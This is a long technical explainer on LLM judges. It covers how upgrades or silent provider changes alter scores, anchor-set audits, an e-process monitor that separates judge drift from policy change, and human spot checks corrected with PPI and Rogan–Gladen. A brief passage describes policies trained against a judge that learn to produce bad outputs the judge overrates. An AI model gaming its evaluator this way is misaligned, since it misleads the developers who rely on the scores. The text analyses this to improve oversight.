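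Even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread in old–new differences across proposals by just 7% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma. When Zhang and Yang measured each proposal's difference twice, the two measurements correlated at only 0.25 for Qwen, so most of the spread was noise that no conversion could remove. The correlation for Gemma was 0.81, so only Gemma is a convincing case of an order change.

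Zhang and Yang also point out that the new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on proposals that reviewers had rated weak, and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. They argue that a global conversion can't represent such a reversal. That is true of a constant shift, but stretching the scale around its midpoint would lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones without changing their order. The rankings and the failed conversions are better evidence that a global conversion doesn't work.

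### An audit of about 200 calls

From these results, Zhang and Yang built a test to run before a new judge grades anything that matters. Both versions grade a small anchor set containing known good and known flawed objects from the domain where the judge will work. With 48 anchors and two versions, grading everything twice takes 192 calls. The developer then asks three questions in order:

| Question | Trigger | Action |
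|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than half the scores on one value, or separation below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Have the ranks moved? | τ between versions below both versions' τ with themselves | Rescore the old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | Versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions at the cutoff | Calibrate on the anchors |

The resolution check comes first because there is no point in recalibrating a judge that gives everything the same score. The check needs both of its triggers because the separation trigger alone can miss a collapsed judge. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, that trigger caught the collapsed Mistral judge in only about half of the draws. The second trigger, which applies when more than half of the scores fall on one value, clearly catches it because 93% of Mistral's scores did.

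Rescoring part of the archive can be enough. In a simulation with Qwen, Zhang and Yang measured how closely different methods matched the proposals selected by a full rescore, using F1, a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. Using the old scores alone gave an F1 of 0.78. Rescoring 80 to 150 proposals and estimating the remaining scores with a statistical model gave 0.90 to 0.94.

The anchors must include both clean and flawed examples, because separation is undefined without both. In random draws of eight anchors, 62% contained only one kind. About 24 stratified anchors were usually enough for working judges.

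Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention and wrote them down as a protocol only after seeing much of the data. They checked the 10% limit by leaving out one upgrade at a time, and any value from 2% to 12% led to the same actions. This shows that the actions don't depend on the exact limit within that range, but three upgrades are too few to show that the limit would work elsewhere.

They then applied two fixed thresholds, 0.30 for separation and 10% for disagreement, to two pairs of models they had not used to set those thresholds.

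| Result on the 48 anchors | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.96 to 5.25 | 4.75 to 5.48 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.45 stricter (0.32 to 0.57) | 0.42 more lenient (0.25 to 0.60) |
| Separation | 3.52 to 3.11 | 1.78 to 2.12 |
| Disagreement at the cutoff of 6 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Action | Calibrate | Calibrate |

The second model in the DeepSeek pair is from a more capable tier, rather than a new release of the same model. Scores in the two pairs shifted in opposite directions on the same proposals and prompt, which is more evidence that a newer or stronger judge isn't predictably harsher.

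Zhang and Yang also rescored 220 proposals from the pool with the GPT pair. Scores shifted by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions disagreed on 33% of accept decisions. The problem was therefore larger than the anchors had indicated, whereas for Gemma the anchors had overstated the shift. Calibrating on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%, but it didn't help a pipeline that selects the top 30%, because a monotone conversion leaves the ranking unchanged.

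These tests don't cover the whole protocol, because the frozen thresholds did not include the question about ranks. On the anchors, the τ between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, lower than each model's τ with itself (0.89 and 0.92). Following the three questions in order would therefore have led to rescoring instead of calibration, as it would have for Qwen, the family where calibration helped most. Since almost any new model will agree with the old one slightly less than it agrees with itself, a developer may want to set a minimum drop in τ before paying for a full rescore. The tests also couldn't show whether the first question would catch a new failure, because neither API pair had collapsed.

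Zhang and Yang say their five pairs can't show how often judge upgrades cause trouble in general. Almost all the evidence comes from research proposals and the rest from code review, and nobody has yet tried the audit on a swap the researchers didn't choose.

### When accuracy or the prompt changes

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues compared judges by how often they matched reference labels on four datasets. They tested Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases, M2 to M2.7. In 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, the only gains that remained significant after correction for multiple tests were from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, on two datasets. On LLMBar, a set of adversarial comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, a broader set, the 32B model scored 77% and the 1.7B model 78%.

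None of the nine comparisons between neighbouring MiniMax releases showed a reliable difference in accuracy, but the releases may still give different verdicts on the same items. Two judges that are each right on 80% of two-way choices can disagree on as many as 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different items. Equal accuracy is a reason to expect similar quality, but a developer who wants to keep old scores needs to compare the verdicts.

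The stronger judges were also less sensitive to the order of the two answers. Qwen3 1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the answers, and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. Because an upgrade can change how much a known bias affects the grades, Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the swap test with each new judge. They also recommend recording how often the software fails to parse a verdict. In their experiment with debating judges, a parsing failure in the first round counted as a vote for answer A. They hadn't logged these failures, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement after debate came from that rule.

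Changing the judge prompt can matter as much as changing the judge model. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (ICLR workshop, 2026), Zhu describes a case in which ChatGPT graded the same eight Gemini outputs with three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. With the first version, the judge ruled that all eight outputs broke the required three-section format, but it found no format violations with the other two. Eight outputs from one setting can't show how large such effects usually are, and the comparison doesn't establish which version was right. But it supports Zhu's advice to treat a prompt edit as a new judge version and never to average scores across versions.

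### Aliases, snapshots and retirement

A developer can avoid an unplanned judge change by pinning the judge, which means always requesting the same version of the model. Whether a model name in an API request always refers to the same version depends on the provider.

A snapshot is one fixed release of a model, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A moving alias is a name the provider can point at a newer snapshot. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it in June, August, October and November 2026. If a company used this alias for its judge, the judge model could have changed four times in about five months without the company editing its own code.

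A model name without a date can refer to a fixed snapshot or be an alias that moves to newer ones. Anthropic gives its models dateless names from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, and each refers to one fixed snapshot. For earlier models, a short name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* from 2025, aliases usually moved within a week of a new release, and the company recommended specific versions for production.

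A judge model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept the model names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A judge that graded screenshots with either model might have given different scores after that date. OpenAI announced this change, but *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendations, warns that the model behind an enterprise endpoint may change without notice. A developer can catch unannounced changes only by continuing to rescore fixed outputs, which is the situation Li's monitoring method addresses.

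Pinning to a snapshot also works only until the provider retires it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. It has scheduled the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after the date in its name. The undated name gpt-5 stops working the same day. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but most will have to change judges.

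OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol and advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching. A replacement judge may not accept the old judge's settings. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't allow a custom temperature, so a company whose old judge ran at temperature 0 would have to change that setting along with the model. Comparing the two judges' scores would still show the total effect of the switch, but not how much of it came from the new model.

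Retirement also sets a deadline for the comparison, because both judges must be available to grade the same outputs. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro snapshot, but the platform withdrew the older one during his study. A developer should therefore grade the anchor set with the old judge at least twice before it shuts down, because one set of scores can't show how much its scores vary between runs. Developers can avoid this deadline with an open-weight model by keeping a copy of the weights, which they can run for as long as the hardware and software support it.

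### A better judge can still invalidate old scores

Switching to a better judge can still disrupt work that relies on the old judge's scores. Of the six open-weight judges that Zhang and Yang tested, Gemma 4 gave scores that most closely followed the human reviewers' soundness ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five. The gap between its scores for clean and flawed anchors was also almost four times as wide as Gemma 3's. These results are a good reason to prefer it for new proposals, but it reordered the pool far more than regrading could explain, so its scores can't be compared with Gemma 3's.

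Thresholds have the same problem. Suppose a company accepts every proposal that GPT-5.4 scores 6 or higher. If it switches to GPT-5.5 and keeps that cutoff, about a third of its decisions on the pool that Zhang and Yang rescored would change, even though the proposals and the company's standard are the same. Some of the new decisions may be better, but the company chose 6 based on how GPT-5.4 scored proposals. It needs to choose a new cutoff from human labels, or at least convert the old one. It might also rewrite the prompt for GPT-5.5, but it would then have to check the new combination of prompt and model.

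A company can repair a comparison over time more easily if it has kept the old outputs. It can have the new judge grade both last month's and this month's outputs, and compare only scores from the same judge. Without the old outputs, it can only convert the old scores, which would leave most of the reordering in place for an upgrade like Gemma's.

A strong result on public benchmarks doesn't establish whether the new judge is better for a particular company. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, some moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a different model came first on each of LLMBar, PandaLM and a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The company's earlier agreement figure doesn't help, because it was measured with the old judge. Having the new judge grade the outputs in the original validation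 set gives a new agreement figure for them, provided people would still label them the same way.

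## Telling a changed judge from a changed policy: monitoring with fixed human-labelled outputs

A company that plans a judge upgrade can compare the old and new versions before it switches. If a provider changes the judge model unannounced, the company can't do this, and the first sign may be a drop in the average score. Suppose the pass rate in the customer-support example falls from 82% to 75%. If the judge still passes 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, the share of good replies has fallen from 80% to 69%. But the pass rate would also fall to 75% if the replies were as good as before and the judge now passed only 86% of the good ones.

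Netflix uses judges to check the short messages that explain why it recommends a title, and sends rejected messages back to the generator for revision. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a sustained drop in the pass rate of first drafts is a sign that the generator has got worse, not that the judge has drifted, although a stricter judge would cause the same drop.

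### How often hosted models change

The best evidence on unannounced changes comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They asked for a single token in reply and recorded the log probabilities that the API reported for the most likely tokens. These vary a little even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only large jumps.

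The study found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints changed, while 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. A developer who rents an open-weight judge from a hosting company therefore can't assume that it stays fixed. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said that it makes changes regularly.

At GPT-4.1 prices this check costs about 14 cents a year, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through the gateway OpenRouter reported. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether any grades changed. Because it sends its own prompt, it would miss an edit to the judge prompt.

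Provider documentation doesn't establish whether a judge model has changed either. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine providers and found that five document model names that customers can pin, and two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

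### Why frozen outputs separate the two

Changing the policy doesn't change the outputs in an anchor set, so only a change in the judge can move their scores by more than the usual noise. Li's *Who Drifted* uses this for continuous monitoring by having the current judge rescore a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals while it grades live outputs.

For each rescored anchor, Li computes a gap:

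gap = judge's score − human label

Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is the average gap over the whole anchor set when monitoring begins. It doesn't have to be zero, so a judge that has always scored slightly too high doesn't trigger an alarm.

The human labels never change, so they cancel out when a developer compares the current average gap between judge scores and labels with the baseline. Any difference equals the change in the judge's average score, so the developer could detect a judge change without labels. The labels show whether the judge has moved closer to human scores or further from them. They also speed up detection if the judge follows them closely, because the gaps then vary less across anchors than the raw scores do.

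### Why repeated significance tests fail

If a developer runs an ordinary significance test on the anchor scores every day and investigates whenever the p-value falls below 0.05, the overall chance of a false alarm rises above 5%. The 5% rate applies to one test at a sample size chosen in advance, and each extra test can produce a low p-value by chance. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this peeking. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the false-alarm rate can reach 100% with unlimited data.

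Even a limited number of looks at the data can greatly increase false positives. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, in which researchers looked at the data 100 times. Testing at p < 0.05 each time gave a false positive in 37.6% of trials, while e-processes, the kind of test Li uses, gave one in about 2%. A judge monitor has no planned end, so it needs a test that stays valid however often the developer looks.

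### Betting that the judge has changed

An e-process can be understood as the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 and bets against a hypothesis, here that the judge hasn't changed. After each rescored anchor, a bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + stake × (baseline gap − current gap)

Li rescales the gaps first, which changes only the units of the stake. If the judge hasn't changed, the term in brackets averages 0, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bettor can't expect to profit. The bettor may use past results to choose each stake, but must choose it before seeing the next score and keep it small enough that wealth can't become negative.

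Suppose the baseline gap is 0.10 and the stake is 0.5. The judge has become stricter and rescores five anchors:

| Human label | Judge's score | Gap | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1.175 | 1.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.925 | 1.14 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1.175 | 1.74 |

The bettor loses on the third anchor but gains overall, because the average gap is now −0.15 instead of 0.10. If the same pattern continued, wealth would reach 100 after about 42 anchors. Li's rule raises the stake as evidence builds up, and at a stake of 1.1, reaching 100 would take about 22 anchors.

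Wealth can also rise by luck when the judge hasn't changed, so the monitor needs an alarm threshold. Ville's inequality justifies setting it at 1/α. If the no-change hypothesis is true, the probability that wealth ever reaches that level is at most α, no matter how long the betting continues (*E-values as statistical evidence*, 2026). *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the result to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital.

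Li's first dataset has five rrubrics, and the monitor places two bets on each, one that the judge has become stricter and one that it has become more lenient. To keep the total false-alarm probability at 10%, each of the ten bets gets 1%, so the threshold is 100.

### The guard window

A second set of bets, the main monitor, tests whether the quality of live outputs is falling. In Li's experiments, a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every output, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30% to correct the cheap judge's scores. The anchors test the stronger judge. If that judge becomes stricter, its scores on live outputs also fall, and the main monitor may raise an alarm even though the policy is as good as before.

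When the main monitor raises an alarm, Li's system therefore waits for a further W outputs before attributing the alarm to a change in the policy. This guard window allows time for the anchors to raise an alarm too.

| Main alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change detected |
| Yes | None before it or within W outputs after it | Outputs changed |
| Yes | Before it or within W outputs after it | Judge changed |
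| No | Yes | Judge changed |

A verdict of "outputs changed" can mean that the policy got worse or that new users are asking harder questions. If the judge and the policy change together, the check is designed to return "judge changed", because the judge's scores on live outputs can no longer be trusted. The developer has no reliable information about the policy until the judge has a new baseline.

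If only the outputs change, the chance of a false "judge changed" verdict is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs and however wide the window is. There is no such limit on the opposite mistake. If the judge changes and the main alarm comes more than W outputs before the anchor alarm, the method wrongly attributes the change to the outputs.

### Rescoring anchors often enough

In one test, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, with some added noise. When the judge rescored one anchor for every five live outputs, the anchor alarm on the first dataset took a median of 120 outputs to go off, or about 24 rescored anchors. At one anchor for every 20 outputs, it took 420 outputs, 300 more, but nearly the same number of anchors (21).

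That delay made the attribution unreliable. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the faster schedule wrongly attributed the judge change to the outputs in none of 60 runs, and the slower one in 48. On the second dataset, the figures were 5 and 58. The slower schedule also used 50 anchors instead of 200, so the rescoring rate wasn't the only difference between them. But Li draws anchors with replacement, so a larger set mainly makes the anchors more representative and doesn't supply more scores per hour. The rescoring rate therefore probably explains most of the difference in errors.

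A more sensitive main monitor also needs faster anchors, because it reacts sooner to a stricter judge. Widening the guard window is the easiest remedy, but the developer then waits longer to learn that the outputs have changed.

### Tests on two datasets

Li ran the method on HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), each with 1,498 human-rated outputs. Each run was a stream of 1,200 outputs, with the change at output 300. Li tested two realistic judge changes, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash and giving the original model a stricter prompt. To simulate a worse policy, Li switched to outputs that the strong judge scored low and the cheap judge scored high.

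The results below use 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five outputs. The runs with the stricter prompt use a guard window of 300.

| What changed | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Correct verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Policy | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Judge model | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge prompt | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Judge prompt and policy | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

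The model swap was the subtler judge change, and the monitor took a median of about 500 outputs to detect it on HelpSteer2. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 outputs, the monitor detected the swap in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A separate comparison in the paper gives a 97% detection rate for the same swap on HelpSteer2 instead of 100%, probably because it excludes two runs in which the alarm came before the swap.

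The swap is a weak test of attribution because the new model was more lenient on average. The main monitor tests only for falling quality, so a lenient judge can't make it flag the policy. The stricter prompt is a better test. With it, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in every run on TL;DR. Li reports the TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the results table contains only 120 runs.

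With the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, a wider guard window reduced how often the method wrongly attributed the score change to the outputs, from 29 of 120 runs at a window of 50 to 18 at 150 and 10 at 300. On TL;DR, where the new prompt lowered scores more and the anchors triggered an alarm sooner, the counts were 5, 1 and 0.

Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. A z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every score, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams. The Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the usual average, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% after Li calibrated it on unchanged streams. But it detected the model swap in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs.

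Running both monitors cost about 64% as much as grading every output with the strong judge. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points, the strong judge's sample for 30 and the anchors for 20. On HelpSteer2, the guard window of 300, which gave the best attribution, cost 68% to 71% of the same baseline. A setting that cost 21% missed most policy declines. These figures exclude the cost of human-labelling the anchors. A company that already grades every output with one judge would pay 20% more to rescore one anchor for every five outputs.

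This is a single-author preprint with constructed streams, and no independent group has reported a replication. The 60 runs per condition reshuffle the same outputs, so they show how reliably the method detects two particular judge changes but don't test it on a wider range of changes. Li chose both changes, and replacing a Pro model with a Flash model may not resemble a provider's unannounced update.

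The streams also left out random variation in the judge's scores. Li stored one score per output for each version of the judge, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. Ayyagari found that real judges vary between identical runs, so a baseline from one pass will be slightly off, and a monitor that runs indefinitely could eventually flag that small error as a judge change. Averaging several baseline passes or ignoring differences below a threshold would reduce the problem. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), which had already applied betting to changes in a model's behaviour, includes such a threshold on distance.

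### Judge changes that an average hides

Li's anchor monitor tracks the average gap, so it can miss a judge change that raises some scores and lowers others. On the correctness rubric in HelpSteer2, swapping the judge model changed the average score by less than 0.01, but the two judges gave different scores to 30% of the outputs. Grading noise may explain some of those differences, since each judge scored each output only once. The new judge's average was slightly lower on this rubric, although Li describes it as more lenient on every rubric.

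The newer Gemma judge that Zhang and Yang tested was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. On an anchor set with equal numbers of each, much of that change would cancel out. Betting separately on the anchors that people rated good and those they rated bad should detect such a change, though each bet would accumulate evidence more slowly. Li's monitor also pools all topics, so it is slow to detect a judge that has changed only on, for example, answers containing code.

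An alarm also doesn't measure how far scores on live outputs have moved. In the planned swaps that Zhang and Yang studied, anchors overstated the shift for Gemma and understated it for GPT.

### What fixed anchors cannot detect

Anchors are old outputs, so a judge can score them exactly as before while misjudging what the policy now produces. Training against the judge makes this likely. In the three-type example, heavy training makes most outputs bad while the average score rises. The judge hasn't changed, so the anchor gap stays at its baseline. The main monitor checks for falling scores, but these are rising, so Li's method would report no change.

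Li's experiments couldn't reveal this failure because they used the strong judge's scores as ground truth for live outputs. Every simulated policy decline consisted of outputs that the strong judge scored low, so the streams never included a decline that the strong judge fails to recognise.

Anchors also can't detect the output shift studied by Kleinkop and colleagues, who change the mix of human scores partway through a stream of online shopping conversations. An anchor set taken from the start of that stream would show no change, however much agreement fell on later conversations.

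The anchors also can't reveal a change in the company's standard while the judge and its prompt stay the same, because the frozen labels still record the old standard. If the company then updates the judge prompt to match its new refund rules, the anchors may raise an alarm. The alarm would correctly signal that the judge has changed, but the gap would be wider because the labels are outdated, not because the judge has become worse.

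If the anchor monitor raises no alarm, it therefore rules out only judge changes large enough to detect on those outputs. The size of change it can detect depends on the rescoring budget, and at the lowest budget it missed the model swap in 56 of 60 runs. Checking whether the judge is valid for current outputs requires new human labels, such as those Netflix collects on about 300 fresh explanations a week during its tests.

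## Fresh human spot checks: what to sample, how many, and when

A spot check repeats the original validation on the policy's current outputs. People label a fresh sample, the judge grades the same outputs, and the developer compares the two. It helps to mix three groups of outputs, because each answers a different question:

| Outputs | Labels | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of current outputs | 200 | How often does the judge agree with people now? |
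| Extra sample of the highest-scored current outputs | 60 | Is the policy producing outputs that the judge overrates? |
| Old outputs, labelled again | 50 | Have the labellers changed their standard? |

These numbers are a starting point, and the arithmetic below shows how much each group can reveal.

### Blind labelling

Labellers shouldn't see the judge's grade or explanation, because either could sway their labels. Eshuijs and colleagues also hid which model had written each response and how long it had trained. A labeller who expects a heavily trained policy to cheat may otherwise find more faults in its outputs. For the same reason, the developer should shuffle the three groups together so that labellers can't tell which outputs are old or high-scoring.

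Two people should independently label some of the outputs to show how closely people agree. For part of the sample, labellers should also rate each output as a whole, without the rubric, to reveal anything the rubric misses.

A developer who uses a spot check to improve the prompt needs new labels to measure the improved judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even reading the disagreements between the judge and the human labels and adjusting the prompt fits the judge to those items, so the error rate measured on them will be too low.

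### A random sample for overall agreement

If the judge matches people on 180 of 200 randomly chosen outputs, its agreement is 90%, with a 95% margin of about 4 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.042

Halving that margin takes four times as many labels. Detecting a change takes more labels than measuring a level, because both samples contain error. The table shows how many labels each of two equal samples needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

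| Agreement falls from 90% to | Labels needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 690 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 70% | about 60 |

A large original validation set reduces the number of new labels needed. The company in the customer-support example validated its judge on 1,000 replies, so it could detect a fall to 80% with roughly 100 to 140 newly labeled replies, depending on the statistical test.

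With small samples, a change of several points may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues found a six-point rise with 100 labels at each stage, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 13.

Overall agreement also hides how imprecisely a random sample measures the judge's accuracy on bad outputs. If 80% of replies are good, 200 labels include only about 40 bad replies. A true-negative rate of 70% measured on those 40 has a margin of error of 14 points either way.

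### Extra samples from the top

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so the judge errors it exploits should be concentrated among them. Suppose the policy produced 10,000 outputs and the developer wants to spot-check the 500 with the highest scores. A random sample of 200 from all the outputs would include only about 10 of those. Sampling 60 more at random from the top 500 would bring that to about 70 labels, alongside about 190 from the other 9,500 outputs.

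If the judge is wrong on 28 of the 70 top outputs (40%) and 19 of the other 190 (10%), simply pooling the labels gives an error rate of 47 in 260, or 18%. That is too high, because the sample contains far more top outputs than the week's outputs did. The correct calculation weights each group by its share of all outputs:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%

The 60 extra labels hardly change the margin on this overall figure, which stays at about 4 points. They do narrow the estimate of how often the judge is wrong on top outputs, to roughly 29% to 51%. With only 10 labels on those outputs, the range would have been about 10% to 70%.

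Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives the general rule of weighting each label by one over the probability that the developer would select that output. In the example, each top label stands for about 7 outputs and each of the others for 50. The developer set these probabilities, so the weights don't rest on a guess about which outputs are missing.

If the judge were wrong on 5% of the top outputs, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors about one time in 20. So a sample of 60 with no errors still allows an error rate of about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 labels, again with no errors.

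A pass-or-fail judge has no top scores, so the extra labels should go to outputs it passed. The developer also needs an ordinary random sample when nearly every output gets the maximum score, as happened with most policies trained against non-reasoning judges. During training, the developer can also have the policy write eight answers to each of 60 random prompts and label the highest-scoring answer to each. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so it is about to make these answers more common.

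Weights matter even more when the developer estimates the judge's two error rates. Suppose the judge passes 80% of outputs, and people label 100 that it passed and 100 that it failed. They find 14 bad outputs among the passes and 82 among the fails. From the raw counts, the judge appears to have caught 82 of 96 bad outputs, or 85%. But each labelled pass represents four times as many outputs as each labelled fail, so the 14 missed outputs count as 56, and the true-negative rate (the share of bad outputs the judge caught) is 82/138, about 59%.

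### Old outputs to check the labellers

Suppose the judge's agreement with human labellers on current outputs has fallen from 90% to 80%. The judge may be making more mistakes on these outputs, or the labellers may now apply a different standard. Relabelling some outputs from the original validation set helps to distinguish these causes.

Some labels will change by chance. At the rate of disagreement in *EUDAIMONIA*, relabelling 50 old outputs would change five or six labels on average, and ten or more in only about 5% of checks. Two labellers who apply the same standard should differ equally often in each direction, so if nine of ten changes go from pass to fail, the standard has probably become stricter.

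The current judge should grade the old outputs too. If its grades for them haven't changed but also match only 80% of the new labels, a change in the human standard could explain the whole fall. If its grades for the old outputs still match 90% of the new labels, the new outputs are the more likely cause. With fifty outputs, a developer can detect only large differences, so a borderline result requires more relabeling.

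### What outdated error rates do to a result

Suppose validation put a judge's true-positive rate at 0.95 and its true-negative rate (TNR) at 0.90, and the observed pass rate then rises from 60% to 80% during training. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts the pass rate for these two rates, gives a rise from 59% to 82%:

(0.60 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.59

(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.82

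But if the policy has learned to write bad outputs that the judge passes, the true-negative rate may have fallen too. If a spot check finds that it is now 0.60, the second figure becomes

(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.73

The policy has improved by 14 points instead of 24. At a true-negative rate of about 0.41, it wouldn't have improved at all, and at 0.30, only 40% of its outputs would be good. All of these cases produce the same observed pass rate, so the developer needs fresh labels to know whether training helped.

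The correction also becomes less precise as the judge gets worse. The denominator, Youden's J, falls from 0.85 to 0.55 in this example, and dividing by a smaller number magnifies every error in the estimated rates. Because J can differ widely between policies, Fiedler recommends reporting it with a confidence interval for each one. On the biology questions, J for the Gemma 4 31B judge was 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's.

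If the judge is poor enough, the developer would do better to use the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the Rogan–Gladen corrected figure to be more precise than the average of the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

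### Combining a few human labels with many grades

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes methods that estimate the judge's error rates, such as Rogan–Gladen, from methods that don't. The best-known of the latter is prediction-powered inference (PPI). It measures how far the judge's grades differ from human labels on average, and removes that difference from the judge's overall result:

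estimate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + average of (human label − judge's grade) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200, it passes 170 (85%) and people pass 154 (77%). The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high in the sample, so prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts 8 points from 80% and estimates that people would pass 72% of all outputs. This is lower than the 77% from the human labels alone because the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of all outputs, which indicates that the sample was unusually good.

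A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge's grades count:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. For a judge with a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a true-negative rate of 0.60, the best λ here is about 0.7, which gives 77% − 3.5% = 73.5%. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

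Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen. Applying their formulas to the two versions of the judge above, with 200 random labels and 10,000 grades, gives these 95% margins:

| Method | TNR 0.90, 82% of outputs good | TNR 0.60, 73% of outputs good |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.3 points | ±6.2 points |
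| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.9 points | ±8.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.2 points | ±4.9 points |

When the true-negative rate drops, Rogan–Gladen becomes less precise than the human labels on their own, while PPI++ still improves on them.

### What PPI requires of the sample

PPI assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs the developer wants to describe. Labelling only complaints, or only outputs with middling scores, breaks this assumption. Unequal sampling is fine if the developer knows the selection probabilities and applies the weights described above.

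The labels must also come from the current policy. In the Rogan–Gladen example, the judge passed 60% of outputs at validation and people passed 59%. Subtracting that one-point difference from the new pass rate of 80% gives 79%, but the correct figure is 82% if the judge's error rates have held and 73% if they haven't. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives 82% in both cases, so it is right only if the rates have held. Neither method is safe with old labels when the policy has been trained against the judge.

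Even correctly collected labels can produce a poor estimate when the judge is weak. In the biology comparison, Fiedler found that PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen, which the raw grades did not. But PPI++ estimated the lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 5, and most of its confidence intervals excluded the true value.

The correction is still needed when the judge's agreement with humans is high. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two conditions with no real difference, where a significance test should report a difference only 5% of the time. With strongly biased judges, tests on the raw pass-or-fail grades reported one about 37% of the time, even when kappa was 0.81. Errors skew a comparison when they favour one condition, and kappa only measures how often the judge errs.

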